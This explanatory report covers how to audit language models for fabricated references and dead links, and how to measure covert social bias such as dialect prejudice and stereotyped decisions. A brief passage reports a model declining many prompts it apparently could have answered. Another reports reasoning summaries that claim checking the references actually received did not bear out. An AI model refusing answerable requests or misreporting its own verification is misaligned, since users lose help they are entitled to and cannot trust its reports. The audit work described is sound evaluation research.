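Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, used it to trace which internal features influenced an answer, and tested the result by changing those features in the real model. In a conversation with a user, features associated with being unable to answer are active by default, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model answered "Basketball"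 when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the default features stayed active and it declined to answer.

The same mechanism can go wrong with references. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not write it. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, the model responded that it could not confidently name one.

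Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" features, which suppressed the features for declining to answer. When the researchers strongly inhibited the "known" features, the model eventually declined. Activating the same features in the question about Batson made it invent a paper. The model had therefore treated a familiar name as evidence that it could answer.

Recalling a paper probably depends on how often its author and title appear together, as with the facts that Kandpal and colleagues counted, and not on the author's fame alone. Among questions that name an author, the riskiest may therefore be those about people who are famous enough to suppress the default refusal but whose papers the corpus seldom mentions by title. Requests by topic could be riskier still, because they contain no unfamiliar name. For a model trained on much text about RFM analysis, such a request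 may have nothing to trigger a refusal, even if the model cannot recall any recent paper on the subject. Neither study tested this, but an auditor could do so by asking for papers first by topic and then by little-known author, and comparing how often the model declines.

The account of Claude is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among the successes. They had to change the features by much more than the features vary in normal use. Activating the features for unknown names was also not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so the account is missing other parts of the mechanism.

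### How far the findings apply to current models

Newer models still invent references. Niimi cites a later test of 1,000 references in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fabricated some when they had to rely on memory. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that even frontier models are prone to inventing numerical codes for medical concepts, some of them difficult to spot. Real codes have a strict format and are hard to memorise.

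The link between frequency and accuracy probably applies to newer models, but the thresholds do not. In *Predictable Confabulations*, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the quality of references from Llama models by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across model families, a tenfold increase in the number of publications on a topic raised it by about 0.08. A larger model should therefore need fewer citations than GPT-4.1 did to recall a paper accurately. The order in which the fields of a reference become reliable is likely to be more stable, because it reflects how people write about papers, such as naming the first author in a blog post but leaving out the page numbers.

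The internal findings are harder to extend to other models. Chen and colleagues located neurons in only one model, and probes behaved differently in a second. Researchers have found signals for familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma, Llama and Claude, so other models probably have something similar. However, steering had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and the 8-billion-parameter Llama than in the smallest Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues suspect more advanced models have more sophisticated ways of assessing their own knowledge. If so, a current model might recognise Karpathy's name and still decline to guess at a paper.

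All these experiments relied on the model's memory. Citation counts should matter much less when an assistant can copy a reference from a publisher's page.

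## Measuring how often models fabricate references

Published estimates of how often language models fabricate references range from 3 to 98 per cent. The models differ greatly, and so do the tests. Some tests count a real paper cited with the wrong year as a fabrication, some force the model to answer, and some let it search the web.

The historical baseline is *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, by Walters and Wilder (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 18 per cent. Among the references to real works, 43 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 24 per cent of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. Both models are long out of date, but the study counted fabricated references separately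 from real ones with errors, which several larger, later audits have not done.

### The steps of an audit

1. Decide what to count. Each answer should be correct, corrupted, fabricated or declined. Misattributed claims need a separate check.

2. Choose topics and prompts that resemble real use, with several fields and a mix of old, recent, famous and obscure work. Let the model give fewer references than requested, or none. Avoid example papers in the prompt. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found that Grok 4 Fast got every reference on artificial intelligence wrong, mostly by stitching together pieces of the examples they had given it.

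3. Fix the model version, the amount of reasoning, and whether web search is on or off. If it is on, check the logs to confirm that the model actually searched.

4. Run each prompt at least three times and have a program extract the title, authors, year, journal and identifiers. Report how many answers it could not read. In the test by Xu and colleagues, this was about 9 per cent of all answers but over half of those from ByteDance's model.

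5. Look up every reference in several databases. Crossref registers DOIs, PubMed covers medicine, and OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover most fields. Google Scholar is a useful last resort for works the others lack.

6. Set the similarity score that counts as a match by running the program on references that are almost certainly real. Xu and colleagues chose 0.9 because only 0.4 per cent of references from published papers scored that low or lower. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) took the share of references that its program could not match in papers up to late 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, as the program's own error rate.

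7. Check a random sample by hand from each group and each model. Automatic checkers can accuse people wrongly: according to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR reported a significant false-positive rate for the one it used in 2026.

8. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole prompts, because references in the same list tend to be right or wrong together.

The hand-checked sample can also correct the final figure:

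fabrication rate = sum over groups of (share of references in the group × share of the group's sample that is fabricated).

Each model needs its own sample of unmatched titles to check. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 used web search to check 100 titles from each of two models that the matching program had failed to find. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 97 were corrupted or fabricated. For GPT-5.1, 79 were, and the other 21 were real papers that the program had missed. Applying the same correction to both models would have overstated GPT-5.1's rate of corrupted or fabricated titles.

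### Ten models and 69,557 references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten small and mid-sized models about 101 topics in four fields, without web search, and extracted 69,557 references. A program looked up each one in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement.

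Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of different words in both. A score of 80 or more is a "confirmed" match, and a score from 65 to 79 is a "probable" one. In the main results, Naser counts everything below 80 as hallucinated.

That strict rate counts corrupted references together with fabricated ones, as four examples show. GPT-4.1 produced the first three in Niimi's tests, and the fourth is a correct reference without its subtitle. The scores are approximate and assume that a wrong year earns no points.

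| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Score | Real paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 | No |
| "Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive", wrong authors and year | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| "Retrieval-augmented generation for knowledge-intensive NLP tasks", wrong last author and year | 60 | 18 | 0 | 78 | Yes |
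| "Switch transformers", right authors and year | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 | Yes |

All four count as hallucinated at the strict threshold, though only the first is a fabrication. At the looser threshold of 65, two of the other three still count as hallucinated.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest strict rate, at 56.8 per cent. At the looser threshold its rate was 22.8 per cent, because about a third of its 6,834 references scored between 65 and 79. To find out what these groups contained, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each, taken from all the models together. It found all 75 confirmed matches, 71 of the probable ones and 8 of those with lower scores. If these proportions hold for Haiku 4.5, the correction gives

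0.340 × 0.053 + 0.228 × 0.893 = 0.222,

so about 22 per cent of its references were to works that the checker could not confirm. Some of these may be real papers under garbled titles. The sample is also small, as 8 out of 75 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 5 to 20 per cent.

Using a model as the checker adds further doubt. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models with search turned on 100 references each, half of them valid. On average, the models judged 38 per cent correctly, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. GPT-4.1-mini was not among them and its task was simpler, but a person should still have checked some of its verdicts.

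### What Naser's comparisons can support

At the strict threshold, the fabrication rate was 26.6 per cent for language processing and AI, 39.4 for biomedicine, 41.8 for climate and environment, and 50.1 for structural engineering. This fits the general pattern that models tend to be more accurate on subjects their training corpus covers better, since AI researchers put much more of their work online than structural engineers do.

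Models also fabricated references more often when asked for recent work. When Naser requested significant advances from 2020 to 2025, the fabrication rate was 74.1 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent for the most influential papers on the same topics. All ten models showed this increase. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern: 28 per cent of references dated 2000 were invalid, rising to 99 per cent of those dated 2025.

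However, both of Naser's rates are higher than the overall rate of 41.7 per cent, which would be impossible if the two kinds of request made up the whole dataset. The appendix describes another kind of prompt, which gave the model a list of papers and told it to pick five. The response totals imply that each model received 606 of these prompts, the same number as asked it to recall papers from memory. Copying from a list is easy, so these answers probably lowered the overall rate, but they may not account for the whole difference. The test statistic for the comparison fits a sample of about 23,000 references, which leaves 46,500 others, and the lists can explain only about 30,000 of those. Naser may also have counted repeated references only once in this comparison, which would raise both rates because models repeat real references more often than invented ones.

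The lists also make the ranking of models unreliable. GPT-5-mini had the lowest strict rate, 11.4 per cent, but gave only 3,555 references. If it picked five papers from every list, 3,030 of those references came from the lists. The remaining 525 amount to less than one for each prompt that tested its memory, though those prompts asked for at least eight. Its fabrication rate from memory could then have been as high as 77 per cent. The dataset is public, so an auditor can recalculate the rates without the lists to find out.

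The real papers that models cited were unusually prominent. Between 77 and 92 per cent were open access, compared with a typical 50 to 55 per cent of published research, and their median citation counts ranged from about 360 to 1,130, compared with a normal range of 50 to 100 in these fields. Models recall famous papers best, but the prompts also asked for influential or significant work. The supplied lists may have added to the skew, since it was strongest in the two GPT-5 models, which probably took most of their references from those lists.

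Naser also reports that no model gave a formal reference in 3,030 answers to prompts that told the models not to cite papers, and concludes that the prompt induces fabrication. But this result shows only that the models followed the instruction. A better control would ask the same questions without mentioning references.

### Why agreement is a sign of a real reference

A reference is more likely to be real if several models give it, or if one model gives it repeatedly. In Naser's data, 16.5 per cent of titles given by only one model matched a real paper, compared with 87.4 per cent of those given by two models and 95.6 per cent of those given by three or more. When the same model was run three times, 28.6 per cent of references that appeared in only one run matched a real paper, compared with 88.9 per cent of those that appeared in at least two.

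A well-known paper is more likely to recur across runs than an invented one because it has one title, which appears in every large corpus. A model that doesn't know a suitable paper can choose from a huge number of plausible titles. Suppose a model lists a particular real paper in half its runs and a particular invented one in 1 per cent. The real paper will appear in at least two runs out of three 50 per cent of the time, and the invented one about 0.03 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday varied because it, too, had many plausible answers to choose from.

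Naser's figures probably exaggerate the effect, because models that choose from the same list will agree more often, and the papers on it are presumably real. But Xu and colleagues found the same tendency without using lists. They measured repetition as the share of references that repeated an earlier title. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invalid ones. DeepSeek scored 0.58 and 0.23, so some models do repeat fabricated references.

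The filter discards real papers that a model recalls only occasionally, and these are often the obscure ones that a researcher most needs help finding. It also does not check whether the year is right or the paper is relevant. Agreement between closely related models is weak evidence that a paper exists, because their output tends to overlap more. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, for example, shared far more titles than most pairs.

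Agreement between models would be misleading if they had learned the same invented reference from published papers. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found little sign of this. They took 50 published passages that each contained a fabricated reference, removed the reference, and asked models to fill the gap. When the models fabricated a reference, it was generally different from the one removed. This could change, because many of the published fabrications may be too recent to be in the models' training data.

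### Different audits of the same models

Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and extracted 331,809 references, half of which a program judged invalid. The invalid share ranged from 14.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan. The researchers manually checked 400 references the program had accepted and 400 it had rejected, and disagreed with only eight verdicts, all rejections.

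The program compared only titles, so it accepted references that had real titles but invented authors, and rejected references to real papers if the titles were badly garbled. The prompt demanded an exact number of references and told the models not to apologise, which left them no way to indicate that they had run out of references.

Topaz and colleagues set a harder task. Their 26 models had to supply the missing reference in 69 biomedical passages, including the 50 whose original reference was invented. For those, there may be no real paper that fits. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title was in none of four databases. Several models appear in more than one audit, with very different rates (in per cent):

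| Model | Naser, strict | Naser, looser | Xu and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 43.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5 | 11.8 | 45.8 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3 | 16.7 | not tested | 83.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4 | 18.0 | not tested | 81.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8 | 22.8 | not tested | 32.7 |

The models also rank differently in the two audits. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest fabrication rate of the five models in Naser's audit and the lowest in the biomedical one. It declined 15 per cent of the biomedical prompts, but its rate would still be the lowest without them.

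### Results for models from 2026

The biomedical audit includes models released up to May 2026, all tested without search. The second column shows the share of answers that named a real paper with a working identifier, and the third shows how many of those had the right authors.

| Model | Real paper, working identifier | Right authors, among those | Fabricated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 18.5% | 0.3% |
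| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 13.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 49.0% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 73.5% | 10.2% | 52.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, found real papers about as often as Opus 4.6 but got far more of the authors wrong. Across all 26 models, the most common mistake was naming the correct first author and then inventing the co-authors. No model gave a fully correct reference in more than 54.6 per cent of its answers.

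Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate because it declined more than half the prompts. Of the references it gave, 21.3 per cent were fabricated, slightly more than for Opus 4.6. This share should have been lower if Opus 4.8 had declined mainly when it would otherwise have fabricated a reference, so it seems to have declined many prompts it could have answered correctly. The comparison is rough, because Topaz and colleagues collected only 382 answers from Opus 4.8 and did not test every model on every passage. An audit should always report fabrications both as a share of all prompts and as a share of the references given.

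More reasoning helps somewhat. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. Their program verified 78.3 per cent of the references at low reasoning effort and 84.8 per cent at high effort. The share with no acceptable match, which may include some real references, fell from 12.4 to 6.8 per cent. The unmatched share is lower than GPT-5.5's fabrication rate in the biomedical test, probably because the model could choose papers it knew instead of filling a particular gap.

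GPT-5.5 also supplied summaries of its reasoning. These mentioned uncertainty and checking details more often at high effort, but within each effort level, more cautious summaries did not consistently accompany better references. An auditor should not treat a model's claim to have checked its references as evidence that they exist.

### Web addresses from models with search

Some models that can search the web still cite pages that appear never to have existed, even though they could copy every address from a page they have visited. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined reports by ten search-enabled systems on 100 research questions. When an address failed to load, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called the address stale if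 there was a copy and hallucinated if there was none.

Between 5 and 18 per cent of each system's addresses were dead, and between 3 and 13 per cent were hallucinated by this definition. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which writes long reports after many searches, had the highest hallucination rate. Deep research systems hallucinated 10.7 per cent of their addresses overall, against 4.8 per cent for ordinary search models, but Gemini produced nearly three-quarters of the deep research addresses. OpenAI's deep research system hallucinated only 3.5 per cent.

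Rao and colleagues describe their figures as conservative lower bounds. This does not follow from their method, because the archive is incomplete. If a real page disappeared before anyone archived it, they would count its address as hallucinated, as they concede in a footnote. The size of this error depends on how much of the web the archive covers. If it holds a share *a* of the real pages that have since gone dead, then

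corrected rate = hallucinated − stale × (1 − a)/a.

Nobody has measured *a* for these pages, so the last two columns try two values:

| System | Hallucinated | Stale | Corrected, *a* = 80% | Corrected, *a* = 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.5% | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 10.5% |

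Gaps in the archive could therefore explain most of the lowest rates, but not most of the rates for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. None of GPT-4.1's dead addresses had an archived copy, which is hard to explain unless the model made them up. However, it cited only 336 addresses. Some live pages also fail to load for an automated checker. When the team retried 65 failed connections with a real browser, about half the sites were working.

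Other errors make the rates too low. Some websites show an ordinary page for any address, so an invented one appears to work. Many academic publishers block automated visitors, and the team did not count blocked addresses as dead. They report that 99.7 per cent of a sample of these addresses were not dead, but for most of that sample the browser reached a paywall or another barrier, which shows that the site works but not that the page exists. Because there are errors in both directions, the 3 to 13 per cent is an estimate, not a minimum. An auditor could improve it by measuring how many pages known to have existed on the same sites are in the archive.

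The team also tested three newer models on over 2,000 expert questions and found that 8.2 per cent of the web addresses were dead. They took these addresses from the search tools' records, so the dead ones may be outdated search results rather than addresses the models made up.

Rao and colleagues built urlhealth, a short program that a model can call to check whether a link works before citing it. They tested it with three models on 435 of the expert questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a preliminary test with the smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5 per cent of links were still dead because the model kept proposing addresses that the tool had rejected.

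The figures below 1 per cent cover only links the tool could confirm as dead. It could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of addresses. In an earlier sample of unclassified addresses, 11 per cent were dead, so the true total may be nearer 2 or 3 per cent. That is still a large improvement for GPT-5.1, but a working link may lead to a page unrelated to the claim.

### Corrupted references from models with search

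When models can search, wrong details in references are a more common problem than invented papers. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references from literature searches with ChatGPT, its deep research mode and Gemini in mid-2025. It found that 3 per cent were fabricated, but 64 per cent had at least one wrong detail, most often the first author.

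*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 real papers. Each model was given a paper's title and first author, with search on, and asked for a BibTeX entry, a standard format for storing references. The models got 83.6 per cent of the fields right, but only 50.9 per cent of the entries were entirely correct. Most errors were omissions, with 10.1 per cent of fields missing and 1.8 per cent fabricated. The scoring checked only the first author's surname. Requiring every surname would have lowered accuracy on the author field from about 91 to 80 per cent.

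Accuracy was 92.7 per cent for famous papers, 82.0 for rarely cited ones and 65.0 for papers from 2025 and 2026. The largest drop was in page numbers, from 93 per cent for famous papers to 41 for recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch see this as evidence that models rely heavily on memory even when they search. Memory probably helps with famous papers, since GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 entries, nearly all of them famous, and got 85 per cent of the fields right. But search engines and databases also cover new papers poorly. Memory cannot explain why GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 60 per cent for 2025 to 35 per cent for 2026, because both years are after its knowledge cutoff.

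The team then gave the models records from clibib, a program that fetches a paper's details from bibliographic databases. The share of fully correct entries rose from 46 to 69 per cent for GPT-5 and from 53 to 70 per cent for Claude when they had to find the paper and call the program themselves. A second method, which fetched the record separately and asked the model to revise its first entry, raised the combined share for all three models from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent.

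Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the second method's better results to separating search from revision. But the second method's task was also easier, because it looked up each paper by the web address or DOI stored in the benchmark, while the models in the first method had to find the address or DOI themselves. A user who knows only a title and an author should therefore expect results closer to those of the first method.

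## Measuring social bias that direct questions miss

A checker can expose a fabricated reference by looking it up, but social bias often shows only across many answers. If a model suggests that Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia lead one on weddings, its answer contains no false statement. The bias shows when the model repeatedly assigns management to the man and weddings to the woman across many couples.

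Researchers can test a model for bias directly by asking for its view of a group. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 did well on such tests. When benchmark questions did not give enough information to single out one person, it correctly said so 98 per cent of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed that women are bad at managing people, but when assigning workshops it tended to give the management one to a person with a man's name, Ben.

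Post-training probably explains the difference. It teaches a model to reject stereotypes that a user states openly. A request to assign two workshops looks nothing like the examples used in that training, so associations from pretraining can still determine the answer.

An indirect test changes a cue to someone's group, such as a name or a dialect, and measures how the model's output changes. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) groups these tests by whether they examine word associations, generated text or decisions.

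### Imbalances in the world, the corpus and the output

Some associations in a corpus reflect the world. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's accountants are women. The corpus records this imbalance accurately if 40 per cent of its accountants are women, but exaggerates it if only 25 per cent are. A model trained on the corpus can then copy its proportion or, in what is called bias amplification, make it more extreme. The table shows the percentage of women at each stage.

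| Case | Workforce | Corpus | Model's output | Corpus | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 | records | copies |
| B | 40 | 40 | 25 | records | enlarges |
| C | 40 | 25 | 25 | distorts | copies |
| D | 40 | 25 | 10 | distorts | enlarges |

The total error is the sum of two gaps:

output − workforce = (corpus − workforce) + (output − corpus).

In case D it is −30 points, half from each gap. Cases B and C have the same output, but correcting the proportions in the corpus would solve the problem only in C. An auditor who compares the output only with employment statistics cannot tell them apart. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* has this limitation. It had seven models write artificial health records for 20 diseases and compared the patients' sex with real figures. Five of the models got the sex ratio significantly wrong for 17 or 18 diseases, but nobody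 knows how much of the error was already in their training data.

Sampling settings alone can produce case D. A calibrated model trained on that corpus gives women a probability of .25 and men .75. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the share of women falls to .0625/(.0625 + .5625), or 10 per cent. Models that favour prominent papers in their citations amplify that bias only if they cite such papers more often than the corpus does. Even case A can lead to unfair treatment if the model treats a particular accountant as a man without evidence.

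### The same tweet in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) developed matched guise probing by adapting a method in which listeners judge recordings of speakers of two dialects.

1. Take 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". A further 2,000 unpaired tweets allow for the fact that speakers of different dialects often write about different things.

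2. Put each tweet into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be", without mentioning race, and record the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

3. For each adjective, average the log ratio of the two probabilities over all the pairs:

   q = average of ln[P(adjective, given African American English) ÷ P(adjective, given standard English)].

   A positive q means that the model associates the adjective more with African American English.

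4. Repeat the test with the words "Black" and "White" in place of the tweets, to measure overt stereotypes.

The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports tests of 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and lists each model's strongest associations. When the prompt named Black people, GPT-4's top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt used the dialect without naming Black people, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

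Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text showed that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the result. The researchers also compared the adjectives with surveys of American stereotypes from 1933 to 2012. The models' covert stereotypes were closest to those of 1933 and more negative than any the surveys recorded. However, the surveys asked people about African Americans by name, so the comparison is between the models' associations with a dialect and the views people were willing to state openly.

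The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a tweet, they favoured conviction for 68.7 per cent of the tweets in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they favoured the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of the tweets in African American English and 22.8 per cent of those in standard English. A tweet has no bearing on guilt, so the test isolates the effect of dialect, but real evidence might outweigh that effect. The percentages also come mostly from old models, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accounting for only 12 of the 48 conditions for conviction and 12 of the 72 for sentencing.

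### Model size and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues measured the strength of prejudice as the average q of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average q of all other adjectives. Larger models showed more covert prejudice than smaller models, but less overt prejudice. Difficulty with African American English cannot explain the larger models' prejudice, because they predicted text in the dialect more accurately than smaller ones did.

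The researchers divided the models into four size groups, leaving out GPT-4. The sample sizes imply that the largest group contained only GPT-3.5, which was also the only remaining model trained with human feedback. The effects of size and feedback therefore cannot be separated for that group.

To study the effect of training on human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which had no such training. Favourability runs from −2 for very negative adjectives to 2 for very positive ones.

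| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of overt stereotypes | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes (P < 0.05) |
| Favourability of overt stereotypes | 0.221 | 1.047 | Yes (P < 0.001) |
| Strength of covert stereotypes | 0.153 | 0.187 | No (P = 0.3) |
| Favourability of covert stereotypes | −1.146 | −1.029 | No (P = 0.6) |

The gap in strength between covert and overt stereotypes grew from 0.018 to 0.306, almost entirely because the overt ones weakened. The results do not show that human feedback made covert prejudice worse, but with only nine prompts per model, the test could have missed a moderate change in either direction. GPT-3.5 also received other training, including on computer code, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

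A strength of 0.187 means that switching to African American English raised the probability of the stereotypical adjectives by about 21 per cent relative to the others. For GPT-3, the figure was 17 per cent. The shifts are modest for a single text, but they could add up if a company used such a model to screen thousands of applicants.

### Word pairs and the decisions that match them

Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair social groups with other concepts. Instead of timing a model, the researchers asked it for the pairs. The prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two group words, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. The score is

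bias = share of the "girl" words that fit the stereotype + share of the "boy" words that fit it − 1.

A score of 1 is fully stereotyped, 0 is balanced and −1 is the reverse of the stereotype. In one test, GPT-4 assigned seven humanities subjects and seven sciences to "girl" or "boy". It gave "girl" five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" two humanities and five sciences, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another test, it matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", for a score of 1.

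The team then wrote decision tasks based on the associations. In one, the model makes up profiles of a Black and a White preschooler in a drawing competition, then suggests which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". Neither choice is clearly offensive on its own, but an unbiased model would give each child "joyful" about half the time.

The study tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, using 33,600 prompts. Word associations were biased for 19 of the stereotypes, although the bias about sexual orientation favoured gay people. The test statistic implies an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations. For decisions the effect was 0.22, which means about 61 per cent of them went against the marginalised group. Larger models tended to have stronger word associations, but size was not clearly related to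 decisions. The models refused about a fifth of the decisions and none of the word lists.

GPT-4's decisions were more biased overall when it compared two people than when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. Even with single-person decisions, it approved unfavourable assignments 85 per cent of the time for members of marginalised groups and 59 per cent of the time for other people.

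### Age and gender in pictures, text and résumés

Most stereotypes have no agreed figure to compare a corpus with. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines a stereotype about age and gender that can be checked against US census data, which show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce.

The researchers first analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women looked younger than men on every platform. In three collections of celebrity pictures with known ages, the average gap ranged from 3.3 years on Wikipedia to 6.5 on the film database IMDb. In the sales, production and service industries, women were older than men according to the census, but Google Images showed the men as older.

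Next, they measured how closely GPT-2 Large associated 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", with gender and age. Categories the model associated more with men also tended to be associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

Finally, they had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The prompt gave no age. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of experience.

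The same model then scored the résumés out of 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. Over 30 years that comes to 1.2 points, which could matter only when applicants have similar scores. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men.

These results are good evidence of distortion, but that depends on what the pictures are compared with. The IMDb pictures may accurately show whom the film industry employs and photographs, yet misrepresent the workforce as a whole.

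The evidence of amplification is weaker. Guilbeault and colleagues say ChatGPT amplifies the bias, but showing this would require comparing its output with the age gap in its training text, which OpenAI has not published. They have better evidence that online pictures affect people. In an experiment with 459 participants, those who found a picture of a woman in an occupation estimated the average age of people in that occupation to be 5.5 years lower than did those who found a picture of a man. People with such beliefs also write some of the text in later training data.

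### Three objections

Psychologists have long disputed whether the Implicit Association Test predicts how people behave, and word associations may also be a poor guide to a model's decisions. Bai and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 a word list and a decision in the same prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the chance of such a decision were 50 per cent at a score of 0, it would be 73 per cent at a score of 1. But GPT-4's word pairs were still in its context when it made the decision, so it may just have continued the pattern. The decisions also closely mirrored the word lists, as the researchers acknowledge. Testing the decision itself is safer. For example, an auditor could run a hiring tool's real prompts on applications that differ only in name or dialect.

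Wording can also change the results, so all three teams varied their tests. Hofmann and colleagues used several prompts, Bai and colleagues shuffled the words and generated new ones, and Guilbeault and colleagues let the model choose the names. In that last test, the men were still 1.3 years older than the women. The average bias persisted across these changes, but its size varied.

Whether a model detects its own bias also seems to depend on the prompt's wording. GPT-4 largely failed to find bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its answers. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairs when a follow-up prompt invited it to question them, but this helps only users who think to ask.

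The third objection is that something other than the corpus may cause the bias. None of these studies retrained a model on altered text, so their evidence is indirect. Hofmann and colleagues argue that web text contains mockery of African American English, and that filters and human feedback target open racism but not prejudice about dialect. Their comparison supports this, since GPT-3 showed covert stereotypes without any human feedback. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Completions from nearly all the base models favoured the in-group and disparaged others, but those from only some of the tuned models did, which also suggests that the bias comes from pretraining.

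Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that alignment training increased bias in word associations. In ambiguous contexts, such as when "black" could mean a race or a colour, the aligned models were less likely to represent race in their early layers. This probably kept their safety training from taking effect.

The corpus filters that wrongly flag African American English may also contribute, as may reward models. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the dialect makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in major datasets, and reward models often score it lower. Of these two possible causes, only the filtering would make the bias a training-data artifact.

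### Replications in 2026

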